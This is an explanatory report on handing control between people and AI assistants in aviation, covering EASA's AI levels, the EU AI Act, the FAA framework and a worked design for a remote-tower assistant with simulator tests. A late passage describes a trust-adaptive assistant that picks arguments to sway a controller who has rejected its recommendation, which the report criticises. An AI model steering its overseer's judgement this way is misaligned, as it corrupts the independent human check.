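Letting operators decide when to hand over control works best when they can anticipate a change and have information the system lacks. A tower controller who expects two arrivals in ten minutes can give the assistant the routine clearances at the other airport before the workload becomes heavy. This approach works badly if overload develops gradually, because people may not notice it in themselves.

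Asking for consent suits cases where the system is likely to detect the need first but the operator has time to judge it. Hobbs and Li similarly recommend human approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a route. Since controllers plan traffic about five minutes ahead, an assistant with a good forecast could ask for their consent before the rush begins, rather than when they are already overloaded.

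Letting the system take control unless the operator vetoes it is reasonable if operators are often too busy to approve a transfer and a mistaken one is easy to reverse. An air traffic controller's automated assistant could take over updating flight information this way. It shouldn't take over landing clearances this way unless the controller has time to consider the change, because a mistake may cause harm before they can reverse it.

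Forced transfer is justified when the person can't respond in time, the danger is clear and a needless intervention would do little harm. An automatic go-around to avoid a vehicle on the runway can meet these conditions if the airspace ahead is clear. A remotely operated ship that has lost its link to shore also has to act alone, since nobody can give it permission. Where a person is present, they should normally have an override that requires a deliberate action, so that a slumped pilot or a stray hand can't trigger it.

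Who should decide also depends on the direction of the transfer. When a system takes over a task without asking, it can at least verify that it is ready to do it. When it forces a task back on a person, there may be nobody ready to do it, so a handback needs the person's confirmation even if the takeover didn't.

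## What do aviation regulators and the EU AI Act ask for?

Regulators could make rules on some of these questions, such as whether the person must confirm a handback. So far, most of what they have published on AI in aviation is guidance or still in draft. The most detailed work comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets objectives for companies seeking approval for an AI system. EASA does not regard the paper as definitive guidance, but it may apply the objectives when assessing a particular project, so companies already have a reason to follow them.

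### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems into six levels, mainly by how much authority the person keeps. Authority here means being able to make a decision without the other side's approval.

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Pointing out nearby aircraft to a pilot |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the person choose an action | Full | Suggesting where to divert |
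| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Full | Preparing the aircraft for landing |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Makes and carries out decisions, which the person can override after an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones with one supervisor |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Makes and carries out decisions with nobody involved | None | A fully autonomous flight |

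EASA considers existing rules for displays sufficient at level 1A, because the person's job hardly changes. From level 1B upwards, people also need explanations, because they have to judge the system's advice or actions. At level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but the person must be able to intervene in any of them.

A 2A system helps the person reach their own goal and follows a division of tasks set in advance. It reports what it has decided or done, but it doesn't need a shared understanding of the situation. At 2B, the person and the system work towards a shared goal, exchange information about the situation and can change the division of tasks in real time.

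EASA explains the difference between levels 2A and 2B with two terms. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that the system could have, and the allocation pattern is the set it has now. For example, a system that manages altitude might control only speed during cruise, but speed, flaps and attitude during the climb. The scheme is fixed at both levels, while the pattern is set in advance at 2A and dynamic at 2B.

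Adaptive automation changes the pattern during operation, which suggests 2B, but the boundary between 2A and 2B isn't sharp. Suppose a tower assistant takes over routine clearances at one airport whenever the other has two arrivals. The pattern changes, but by a rule the designer set in advance, and the controller may keep full authority. A designer who wants consistent handovers has good reason to stay close to 2A, because the flexibility that defines 2B makes handovers harder to predict.

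At 2A, the person must also be able to cross-check every decision. In the earlier veto example, the controller had time for this in a quiet hour but not in a busy one, so the same assistant would fit the description of 2A only part of the time. EASA's level can't reflect this because it is a fixed label based on the most the system can do. CODA moves between three modes but would get one level for all of them. If in doubt, applicants should assume the higher level.

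At level 3A, the person no longer watches continuously and steps in only when an alert shows they need to, much like the passive operator of a remote ship. Accountability also becomes less clear. At level 2, the person remains accountable for the operation, but EASA acknowledges that giving a system full authority will require separate thought about who is accountable.

The levels apply only to systems that contain machine learning. They do not cover an adaptive system with hand-written thresholds and no learned parts, although such a system could surprise a controller just as much.

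### What EASA wants from designers

Issue 2 contains 34 human-factors objectives and a separate group of objectives on explanations. Most come with suggestions for how to comply. EASA wrote the teamwork objectives mainly for level 2B.

Applicants should describe which tasks the person will do and which the system will do. A task can belong to either, but never to both at once. A 2B system should be able to change this division and accept changes from the person, such as an instruction to handle the radio for the rest of the flight. The person must also be able to see which tasks currently belong to whom. One error EASA expects is that people will leave a task undone because they believe the system is doing it. This error is likely when a task is transferred to them without notice.

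EASA also wants the person and the system to share an understanding of the situation. It calls the machine's side a "situation representation" to avoid implying that a machine is aware. The system should build this representation from data about the equipment, the surroundings and the person, share the relevant parts, and correct it when the person asks. Applicants should show in trials that the representation matches the user's understanding. In a tower simulator, an instructor could check for failed handovers by freezing the traffic and looking for mismatches between the controller's and the assistant's lists of who is handling each aircraft.

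Another objective is for the system to detect poor decisions that the operator makes under time pressure. EASA suggests listening for stress in the operator's voice, among other methods. Voice stress has the same weakness as other estimates of an operator's state, since a controller can sound stressed and still decide well.

Explanations should be clear, valid and relevant enough for the person to judge whether a decision is appropriate, and the person should be able to ask for more detail. The system should warn them in time when it is operating in unsafe conditions, and their training should cover what to do when the system's confidence is low. These objectives support calibrated trust because they help people recognise when the system is likely to fail.

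EASA's advice on how much to explain is less helpful. It asks designers to consider how much people trust the system, and notes that trusting users may accept less detail while distrustful ones may want more. A designer who follows this could give the least information to the people most likely to accept a wrong answer. Srinivasan and Thomason had more success with the opposite approach, in which a highly trusted assistant gave reasons it might be wrong.

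Explanations are also difficult to time. EASA wants the system to explain short-term, tactical actions before it takes them, for example by telling the crew that it is about to lower the landing gear. But EASA accepts that a real-time explanation has no benefit in a time-critical situation, and short-term actions are often time-critical. If a vehicle enters the runway, a tower assistant can display "vehicle on runway" as it sends the aircraft around, but the rest of the explanation has to come later.

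EASA bases its objectives for overrides on the existing practice of having a second person check important decisions. Where procedures require such a check, the system should request it, provide the necessary information and leave enough time to intervene. It must also be able to act on a rejection. These objectives rule out a veto period too short for anyone to use, but they include no method for determining how long is enough.

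EASA is strictest about overreliance, saying that applicants should ensure the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance". No useful system can meet that requirement literally, and elsewhere in the same paper EASA expects reliable AI to make overreliance more common. In practice, applicants have to test whether users can oversee the system, because that is how EASA distinguishes acceptable reliance from overreliance.

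A test of the ability to oversee could miss much of the problem. Operator A, who accepted most of the wrong recommendations in the earlier example, could pass because they may have had the training, information and time to check each one. A better test would be to count how many deliberately inserted errors people accept.

### What is binding and what is still a draft

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal turns the themes of the concept paper into general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular fields. EASA intends to amend the regulations on air traffic services, controllers' licences and aerodromes, among others.

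In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its proposed rules would classify systems by their authority, restrict AI at first to less critical functions, and prohibit safety-related systems from learning during operation. Developers could update a model only through a controlled and documented process. An assistant's switching rule would then stay the same between updates, but controllers would need training on each update.

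The limit on critical functions could affect a tower assistant more. Regulators grade aviation software by the harm a failure could cause. In Issue 2, EASA planned to reject machine learning in the highest grades at first, for both aircraft and air traffic systems. EASA might accept an assistant that proposes an arrival order for a controller to approve but reject one that issues landing clearances, since a wrong clearance can kill people.

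The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This position would exclude level 2B, where the person's authority is only partial. It would keep responsibility clear, but would also rule out the machine authority that Inagaki defended for cases where a person can't decide in time.

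In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3. The proposal covers operations in which the person is remote or absent, and adds two techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. The guidance on level 3A matters most for handovers, because the person may have to take over knowing little about what has happened.

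The texts therefore differ greatly in legal weight:

| Text | Legal weight | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 on air traffic services | Binding | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on those who write EU aviation rules | In force |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Published March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft | Comments closed March 2026 |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Comments closed 12 August 2026 |

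*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the NPA.

Binding rules on human factors are weaker for air traffic control equipment, including remote towers, than for large aeroplanes. Designers of large aeroplanes have to meet a certification standard that aims to prevent crew errors and help crews manage those that occur. For air traffic control, EASA acknowledges that Regulation 2017/373 has no requirement to consider human factors when designing equipment or introducing new technology. Air traffic service providers must assess the safety of any change to equipment, procedures or people, so they can't ignore the controller entirely. But the regulation doesn't require them to test whether the controller can understand an assistant, override it or take over from it.

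### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's general law on AI, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
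- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item is harder to satisfy in aviation than in a factory. When the autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected, the aircraft was not in a safe state. A tower assistant that stops halfway through an approach must leave the pilot with a valid instruction and clearly signal to the controller that they are now responsible for the aircraft.

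Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal. A reliability indicator alone made little difference in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, and a warning in a training course may achieve even less when a controller is busy.

Article 14 applies to makers of cockpit and tower assistants only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. When the European Commission adopts rules on airworthiness, air traffic management or drones that concern AI systems used as safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. "Take into account" leaves room to adapt those requirements, so the aviation version need not include a literal stop button. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements.

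Under this arrangement, the date Article 14 starts to affect cockpits and towers depends on when the EU adopts the aviation rules, not on the Act's own timetable. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages (EASA, 2026). In the original timetable, the requirements for high-risk systems applied from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone both dates.

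The EU AI Act does not bar large language models from safety-critical systems, although some aviation papers claim that it does. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, and using a language model in a safety-critical system is not among them. The Act allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements, whatever technique they use, and has separate obligations for developers of general-purpose models.

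Aviation approval is the main obstacle for language models. EASA's Issue 2 covers only systems trained on a fixed set of data before approval. In it, EASA asks applicants to show that a model performs reliably across its declared conditions, which is difficult for a model that can produce almost any text. But EASA has not ruled out language models, and it included them in the programme of its September 2026 AI conference.

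The Act's prohibition closest to adaptive automation covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, and the Act's introductory text mentions systems that detect it in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore doesn't cover a trigger that responds to a controller's fatigue, but a system that infers frustration from a controller's voice would need a genuine safety purpose.

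### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with the task instead of the system. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) distinguishes four categories:

| Category | Who performs the task | Must the pilot monitor the automation? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The pilot, with help | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | The automation | Yes | Yes |
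| Alternative | The automation, possibly only in some conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | The automation, in all conditions | No | No |

This suits adaptive automation better than a single level for the whole system, since one aircraft can have several categories of automation. A pilot might have to supervise speed control but not fuel management. However, the framework doesn't explain how a task should move between categories during a flight. Alternative automation is the difficult case, because the pilot doesn't have to watch it but must do the task in any conditions it can't handle. It could therefore hand a task back to a pilot who has not been following it.

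The FAA wants designers to reduce the number of modes, settings and combinations that a pilot has to manage, and to make the system's behaviour predictable and unambiguous to the pilot. It mentions making control tasks fully autonomous as one option. This removes the handover, but the automation must then cope with every possible condition because nobody can step in. An adaptive system adds transitions, so its designer would have to show that the benefit justifies the extra complexity.

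The two agencies also disagree about language. EASA built level 2 around "human-AI teaming", while the FAA advises against even the words "teaming" and "assistant", in line with its earlier advice against personifying AI. The FAA is more realistic than EASA about overreliance. It treats overreliance as a risk that grows with the use of automation, whereas EASA wants applicants to eliminate it. The FAA also makes the manufacturer responsible for a design that is safe given the performance and behaviour expected of pilots. The 737 MAX accidents show why it matters who checks those expectations. The framework sets out principles and is not binding.

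It also concerns aircraft, so it doesn't cover the AI that the FAA is acquiring for air traffic management. In June 2026, the agency contracted Air Space Intelligence to supply software and AI for its national Command Center. *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in a September speech on the wider modernisation of air traffic control, the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said AI would give controllers information, for example about routes around bad weather, and promised "a slow roll into the airspace". By October, public concern about the new tool had led the company's chief executive to respond in an interview, according to *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026).

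As Duffy describes it, the AI will at first leave all operational decisions to controllers. That would put it at level 1 on EASA's scale, where no control is handed over. Controllers still need calibrated trust, because a route the AI suggests can influence their decisions. Duffy's promise is also a political statement about initial use, and it doesn't prevent the agency from giving later versions more authority.

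### How far the texts cover the three requirements

The texts cover meaningful human control best. EASA and Article 14 both require that people can understand a system and override it. EASA also addresses tracing. It asks that systems record enough to reconstruct what they did, how the person interacted with them, and when cooperation between the two broke down. An investigator could then see whether a controller had a real opportunity to object to a clearance. The texts give less coverage to tracking, the condition that the system must respond to the right human reasons. Meeting that condition depends largely on how well applicants define the system's goals and choose its training data.

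These texts partly cover calibrated trust. The objectives on explanations and limits should help, but none of the texts caps how many wrong outputs people may accept or how many right ones they may reject. An applicant could therefore provide all the required information without showing that people rely on the system more appropriately as a result.

Of the three topics, consistent handover gets the least attention. EASA's objective of showing who has which task is valuable, but another objective could undermine it. EASA wants a Level 2B system to adapt how it communicates to the situation and to the person's state and preferences. A handback might then be signalled by a spoken message in one case and a flashing label in another. Designers can avoid this by exempting handover signals from this adaptation, or by always giving the same core signal and adapting only what accompanies it.

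None of the texts sets a measurable standard for handovers. EASA wants information to arrive "in a timely manner", and the FAA wants pilots to have "sufficient time to intervene". The UN rules for automated cars, by contrast, require at least 10 seconds between the request to take over and the start of the minimum risk manoeuvre. One number would not suit all of aviation, because the same EASA objectives apply to cockpits, control towers, drones and maintenance. But regulators could require each applicant to declare a time budget and show that people can meet it.

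The concept paper already contains a basis for this. EASA wants applicants to define metrics, target values and thresholds, and to use them to check in service that their design assumptions still hold. EASA is mainly concerned with assumptions about operating conditions, but the time a person needs to take over is also a design assumption. If Boeing had been required to test its three-second assumption against crews' real responses, it might have found the error before the accidents.

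A standard of this kind would also require enough trials. Suppose an applicant declares a time budget of 30 seconds and wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that controllers meet it in at least 95 per cent of handbacks. If every trial succeeds, 59 are enough, because a system with a success rate of only 95 per cent would pass them all less than 5 per cent of the time:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Showing a success rate of 99 per cent would take 299 trials without a failure. The trials would also need to test many controllers in heavy traffic without advance warning, since 59 quick responses from a few people who expect the alarm would reveal little about the slowest responses. Simulators make this many trials affordable, so cost is not a good reason to leave "timely" undefined.

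## How can the three requirements be built into one design, and where do they conflict?

Since no aviation regulator sets a measurable standard for handovers, designers have to write their own. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* provides the most detailed starting point, a list of 165 requirements phrased as questions for design teams. Of these, 51 overlap with EASA's guidance, and many of the others concern matters that EASA covers less, such as staffing and wellbeing.

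| Area | Requirements | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Users take part in the design |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Who is in charge, and who changes the division of tasks |
| Sense-making | 44 | The person understands the situation and the AI's reasons |
| Communication | 21 | Dialogue, speech and gestures |
| Teamworking | 11 | The whole crew has the same picture |
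| Errors and failure management | 13 | People can detect the AI's mistakes and recover |
| Competencies and training | 18 | People learn the new skills they need |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

The counts add up to 167, so either the total or one of the counts is slightly wrong.

Between December 2023 and January 2025, the designers of three HAIKU prototypes went through the list, usually spending a full day on each prototype. One is the tower assistant that sequences landings and take-offs. Another finds alternative airports for a diverted flight in under a minute, a job that takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes. The third, FOCUS, helps a lone pilot after a shock such as a lightning strike. It detects that the pilot is startled from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, then tracks the pilot's gaze and highlights any instrument that the emergency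 procedure requires but the pilot has missed.

The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues for its designers to consider or test. The designers refined how the display shows whether the assistant is on and added a voice that names the instrument to look at. They also considered whether FOCUS might interfere with other alarms and whether it should adapt to individual pilots.

Kirwan reports that all three teams found the exercise useful, but nobody compared them with teams that worked without the list, so its effect on safety is unknown. Some of the "yes" answers also meant little. The teams answered that the human was still in charge of all three prototypes, although one of them, the tower assistant, changes the landing order if the controller does nothing. They also answered "yes" to a pair of questions about whether users avoided trusting the AI too much and learned to recognise its malfunctions.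 But users avoided trusting it too much because they knew it was a prototype, and nobody had taught them to recognise malfunctions.

The questions become more useful when a designer turns them into tests. Some are easy to convert and others aren't:

| Question, quoted or in brief | Concern | Can a designer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| "can the human reject a task?" | Autonomy | Yes, by having controllers reject tasks in a simulator |
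| Do the designers know when and why the level of autonomy changes? | Autonomy | Yes, by searching the logs for changes that the rules don't explain |
| If the AI gives up control unexpectedly, does the person have enough information to take over safely? | Oversight | Only after defining "enough" and "safely", for example as a correct instruction before a deadline |
| Can the person keep a strategic overview? | Oversight | Partly, by freezing the simulator and asking about the whole situation |
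| Do enough displays work without the AI to show the system's true state? | Failure | Yes, by planting an error and checking whether people can find it on those displays |
| Is the AI robust in rare and extreme cases? | Failure | Only for the cases that testers think of |

A list of separate questions also doesn't show when two requirements conflict. Kirwan asks for explanations at several levels of detail and a workload that lets people stay ahead of events. An assistant could meet each requirement in a separate test but fail when a busy controller needs both.

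### Drawing who does what

Team design patterns make such conflicts easier to see because they show the whole division of work on one page. A pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem in teamwork between people and machines. It includes a diagram of who does what, a list of what the person and the machine must be able to do, and the expected advantages and drawbacks. A companion interaction pattern shows how tasks and authority move between the person and the machine over time.

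van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, developed a pattern for a naval operator who supervises several uncrewed boats. They began with two simpler patterns. In one, the system proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. In the other, the operator set goals, and the system chose and carried out the tasks unless the operator intervened. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that became increasingly urgent, and neither pattern was clearly better throughout. The researchers therefore combined them:

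| Stage | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers and filters sensor data | Can see the detailed data |
| Interpret | Labels what it has detected and gives reasons | Can check an unfiltered view |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions | Can choose a different action |
| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres, but waits before safety-critical ones | Approves safety-critical actions |

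Two more experts evaluated the combined version, and the researchers concluded that the right level of automation depends on the stage and the situation. Four experts are too few to show that the pattern works, but the researchers found likely problems by drawing it. They list confusion about who is in control and a risk that operators who rely on the system's interpretation will intervene too late.

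The interaction pattern has a more serious problem. Van Tuijn and colleagues label safety-critical actions "human-approved", but the system may carry them out after explicit approval or when a visible countdown ends. If the countdown ends while the operator is dealing with another boat, the system can act without anyone's approval. Van Tuijn and colleagues also propose locking critical tasks to the human-approved mode for the whole mission. This would guarantee human control only if the system treated a lack of response as a refusal.

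### A design for the tower assistant

The same method can complete the remote tower example, in which one controller is responsible for two airports. The resulting design is more ambitious than any system in use. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no operational system automates controllers' decisions. Current tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but do not recommend actions.

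CODA is a good model for choosing the assistant's functions, because Veyrié and colleagues name calibrated trust, meaningful human control and consistent handover as constraints on that choice. CODA may take a task only if the situation is unambiguous and the task doesn't affect the separation between aircraft, has limited consequences, and remains visible and reversible. These conditions apply to the situation rather than the type of task, so CODA may help with a speed change that smooths the traffic, but not with the same speed change if it keeps two aircraft apart.

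For the tower, this suggests the following functions:

| Function | When the assistant may do it | Who authorises it | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update flight information | At any time | The controller, at the start of the shift | The update stands, with a mark beside it |
| Propose a landing order | When either airport has several aircraft | The controller, for each order | The old order stays |
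| Give routine approach clearances | For one aircraft at the quieter airport, with no other traffic in its way and all cameras working | The controller accepts the transfer, and can then veto each clearance | No transfer takes place, but after a transfer each clearance goes out when its veto period ends |
| Send an aircraft around | When the runway is blocked, or the aircraft has no landing clearance at the deadline | Managers, through a published procedure | The aircraft goes around |
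| Clear aircraft to land or take off, or handle emergencies | Never | Not applicable | The assistant gives no clearance |

The trigger is a forecast that both airports will have an arrival within the same five minutes. The controller can see these arrivals on the flight list, so the trigger doesn't depend on a hidden estimate of their workload. At least five minutes before the overlap, the assistant offers to take the aircraft at the quieter airport. If the controller accepts, a double tone sounds and the aircraft's label turns blue. The assistant doesn't offer to take the same aircraft twice, which prevents control from switching back and forth.

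Each clearance then appears on the screen for 15 seconds before the assistant sends it. The countdown pauses while the controller is talking to a pilot. The controller can stop a clearance before transmission begins, and can take the aircraft back at any time.

When the aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway, a single tone sounds and the screen prompts the controller for a landing clearance. This planned handback happens at the same place on every approach. At 140 knots, the controller has 77 seconds before the aircraft reaches the go-around deadline at 1 mile, well above the 50 seconds that a startled controller needed in the earlier time budget. When the controller confirms, the label turns white. If they don't, an alarm sounds and the assistant sends the aircraft around.

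If the runway is blocked or an emergency call comes in, the assistant hands the aircraft back earlier and shows the reason on the screen. It immediately stops giving routine clearances, but can still send the aircraft around if the controller doesn't confirm in time. This fallback works only if the climb-out path is clear, so the assistant must check that path before offering to take an aircraft, and return the aircraft early if the path becomes blocked.

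The log should record each offer, response, clearance and handback, along with the forecast behind it, the software version and who approved the settings. It should also show how long each clearance was visible and what else the controller was doing. Otherwise, an investigator could mistake a lack of response for consent. Kirwan warns that after one accident a court might ask operators why they followed bad AI advice, and after another why they ignored good advice. A log of what the controller could have known at the time offers operators some protection in both cases.

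Kirwan also notes that pilots may worry about recordings of their bodily signals, since these could affect whether they are judged medically fit to fly. This design avoids the problem by not using such signals.

### Three requirements that a simulator can test

Each requirement needs to be stated as a test that the assistant could fail. The pass marks below are examples, and a real project would have to justify them with a safety assessment.

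| Requirement | Testable statement | Measure | Illustrative pass mark | Simulator test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | Controllers accept good landing orders and reject bad ones in every condition | Overreliance and underreliance | At most 10% and 20%, in each condition | Plant orders that break a spacing rule, in light and heavy traffic, in clear weather and fog |
| Meaningful human control | Controllers can stop a wrong clearance whenever the assistant is allowed to send one | Share of wrong clearances stopped before transmission | At least 95% in the heaviest permitted traffic | Plant wrong clearances while the other airport is busy |
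| Consistent handover | Controllers take aircraft back in time and know why | Share of handbacks confirmed within 60 seconds with the correct reason | At least 95%, with no disagreement about who has an aircraft | Trigger planned and unexpected handbacks, then freeze the screen and ask who has each aircraft |

The tests for trust and control look similar, but their failures need different remedies. If a controller misses a wrong clearance, the instructor can replay it later without time pressure. If the controller then spots the mistake, they probably lacked time before, so the assistant should send fewer clearances or allow longer for a veto. If they still miss it, they probably don't understand where the assistant fails and need better training or information.

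Planted errors are useful only if they are rare, because controllers who expect frequent errors will check more carefully than usual. The trust test therefore needs many orders. To show with 95 per cent confidence that overreliance is below 10 per cent, the test needs 29 wrong orders, and controllers must reject all of them, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. If one order in ten is wrong, that means 290 orders in each of the four conditions, or 1,160 in total. Forty controllers could judge 29 orders each. If the test allows controllers to accept one wrong order per condition, each condition needs 46 wrong orders instead of 29.

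Existing trials provide parts of such a test. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes CODA's final simulation, which used three traffic patterns: a gradual rise, a gradual fall and two sudden peaks. The gradual fall is valuable because it tests whether controllers pick up their tasks again after a rush. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a trial from another European project, JARVIS, in which 21 commercial pilots flew each of three situations twice in a cockpit simulator, once with a digital assistant and once without. Because each pilot flew under both conditions, differences in skill between pilots can't be mistaken for effects of the assistant.

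### Explanations and vetoes compete for the same minutes

Passing all three tests at once is harder than passing any one of them, partly because the information needed for calibrated trust takes time to read. The busy controller in the earlier example had time to consider 50 clearances an hour, at six seconds each. If each came with an explanation that took four seconds to read, the controller could consider only 30. Explanations can therefore improve the controller's judgement of some clearances while leaving no time to consider others.

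Supervision also takes effort when the assistant explains nothing. Bonelli reports no significant change in mental workload among the four controllers who took part in CODA's final validation, although CODA's summary of the validation listed workload among the improvements. He attributes the lack of change partly to learning a new system and partly to having to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. Vigilance and situation awareness did improve, so the assistant may still have been worthwhile.

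The usual remedy is to show a short reason automatically and the rest on request. CODA's short messages cover what has changed, which flight it concerns, why now, what will happen next and what the controller can do. HAIKU's tower assistant shows a single line. But controllers ask for details only when something looks odd, so they may miss a plausible mistake. Designers can reduce this risk by automatically showing more whenever the assistant is outside its usual conditions, for example in fog. Controllers then have more to read when the work is already difficult, but the US Army experiment gives no good reason to hide the information.

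CODA originally gave controllers five seconds to veto an action. Feedback at the final workshop, which included two expert controllers, was that five seconds was "much too short", ten was better and 15 better still. In 15 seconds, an aircraft at 140 knots covers about 0.6 nautical miles. Pausing the countdown while the controller is talking would slow the assistant most when the controller is busiest. If they are talking two-thirds of the time, a 15-second countdown takes 45 seconds, and the aircraft covers 1.75 nautical miles.

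To recover the time, the assistant could show all the routine clearances for an approach when the controller accepts the aircraft, and let them approve the whole plan. It would then need a new approval only to deviate from the plan. This replaces many small decisions with one that the controller can make before the rush. However, they would be approving the later steps before knowing what the traffic will look like, so the plan should expire if another aircraft or vehicle appears.

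### Adapting to the operator

Adapting a system to each person can make it harder for everyone to predict. Bonelli argues for basing assistance on an operator's own limits instead of fixed thresholds. The argument has some force, because if one controller becomes overloaded with six aircraft and another with nine, a common threshold of seven triggers help too late for the first and unnecessarily early for the second. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) raises a related regulatory concern, criticising an assistant for en-route controllers because it doesn't distinguish between experienced and inexperienced users.

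But with personal thresholds, colleagues can't tell from the traffic who has which task, and the estimates the thresholds depend on may be poor. In CODA's trial, predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate.

One compromise is to publish two or three settings, let each controller choose one before the shift, and keep the chosen setting on display. Everyone can then learn what each setting does. The settings will suit individual controllers less closely, and some controllers will choose badly, especially if they are too proud to pick the setting with the most help. An instructor could use simulator results to advise them. Designers can also personalise things that don't affect who has control, such as text size or the order in which details appear.

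Adapting to the operator's trust creates a more fundamental conflict. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant presented arguments for its recommendation when trust was low and against it when trust was high. In a tower, the controller's judgement is supposed to be a check on the assistant, and that check is no longer independent if the assistant selects its arguments to influence the controller.

Suppose fog makes the assistant misjudge the distance between two aircraft, and the controller rejects its landing order. The assistant classifies the rejection as undue distrust and presents more reasons for that order. If the controller gives in, the log will record the approval as freely given.

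The safest remedy is to show every controller the same evidence for and against a recommendation, however much they trust the assistant. Controllers would lose some of the benefit that Srinivasan and Thomason found, and would have more to read. Trust-based prompts are easier to justify in training, where an instructor knows the right answer and can discuss the decision afterwards. If an operational system uses them, it should take its reliability figures from independent records, tell controllers that it is estimating their trust and log every change to the display. Kirwan's requirement for displays that don't depend on the AI is also important, because these displays give controllers something to check the AI's arguments against.

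### Practice and software updates

Controllers also need regular practice without the assistant. Controllers in HAIKU's tower trials said they would probably use it mainly when workload was high, partly to avoid losing their skills. CODA's workshops also produced advice to use the system in moderation.

Every hour of practice without the assistant gives up some of the benefit of automation. Suppose a controller works 120 hours a month and does 14 of them without the assistant, the number British controllers need to stay qualified. If the assistant saves equal effort in every hour, practice loses about 12 per cent of the total saving. Managers will be tempted to schedule practice in quiet hours, when the least saving is lost, but an hour with two arrivals is poor preparation for taking over in a rush. Practice in heavy traffic needs a second controller on standby, and practice in a simulator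 takes staff away from the tower.

Manual practice can also undermine consistent handover if the system chooses when it happens. An assistant might return tasks because the controller is out of practice, even though nothing visible in the traffic has changed. Putting manual periods on the roster solves this problem because the controller knows when they will begin. A supervisor can also postpone them in bad weather.

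Software updates threaten what controllers have learned about the assistant, even when they improve it. Take the earlier assistant, which is right 95 per cent of the time in light traffic and 60 per cent in heavy traffic, so a controller who gets 75 per cent right alone should rely on it only in light traffic. Now suppose an update changes the assistant's figures to 90 and 85 per cent:

| | Right in light traffic, out of 100 | Right in heavy traffic, out of 100 | Total |
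|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 95 (assistant) | 75 (controller) | 170 |
| After, with the old habit | 90 (assistant) | 75 (controller) | 165 |
| After, with a new habit | 90 (assistant) | 85 (assistant) | 175 |

The assistant's average rises from 77.5 to 87.5 per cent, but the controller makes more mistakes until they change their habit. A release note that gives only the higher average would not help, because the controller needs to know how the assistant's performance has changed in each kind of traffic.

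Developers could avoid the temporary loss by rejecting any update that makes the assistant worse in some condition, but they would then have to give up this update, which would be worth having once controllers had adjusted. They could also release updates only twice a year, each with new reliability figures, simulator training and a repeat of the three tests, but known faults would then remain for months. If a fault is dangerous, developers can switch off the affected function immediately, because controllers can learn that the assistant no longer does something more quickly than they can learn a new pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

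Even when the software is frozen, new aircraft types or procedures can make a model less accurate, which engineers call drift. The SafeTeam Consortium found no mechanism for detecting drift in the en-route assistant it reviewed, and suggested tracking indicators such as the number of times controllers intervene. But fewer interventions could mean either that the assistant has improved or that controllers have stopped checking it. Managers should also have experts judge a random sample of the assistant's outputs, including ones that nobody challenged. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) also recommends procedures for continuous monitoring, as well as training in what AI agents do well and badly.

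### Designs that the requirements rule out

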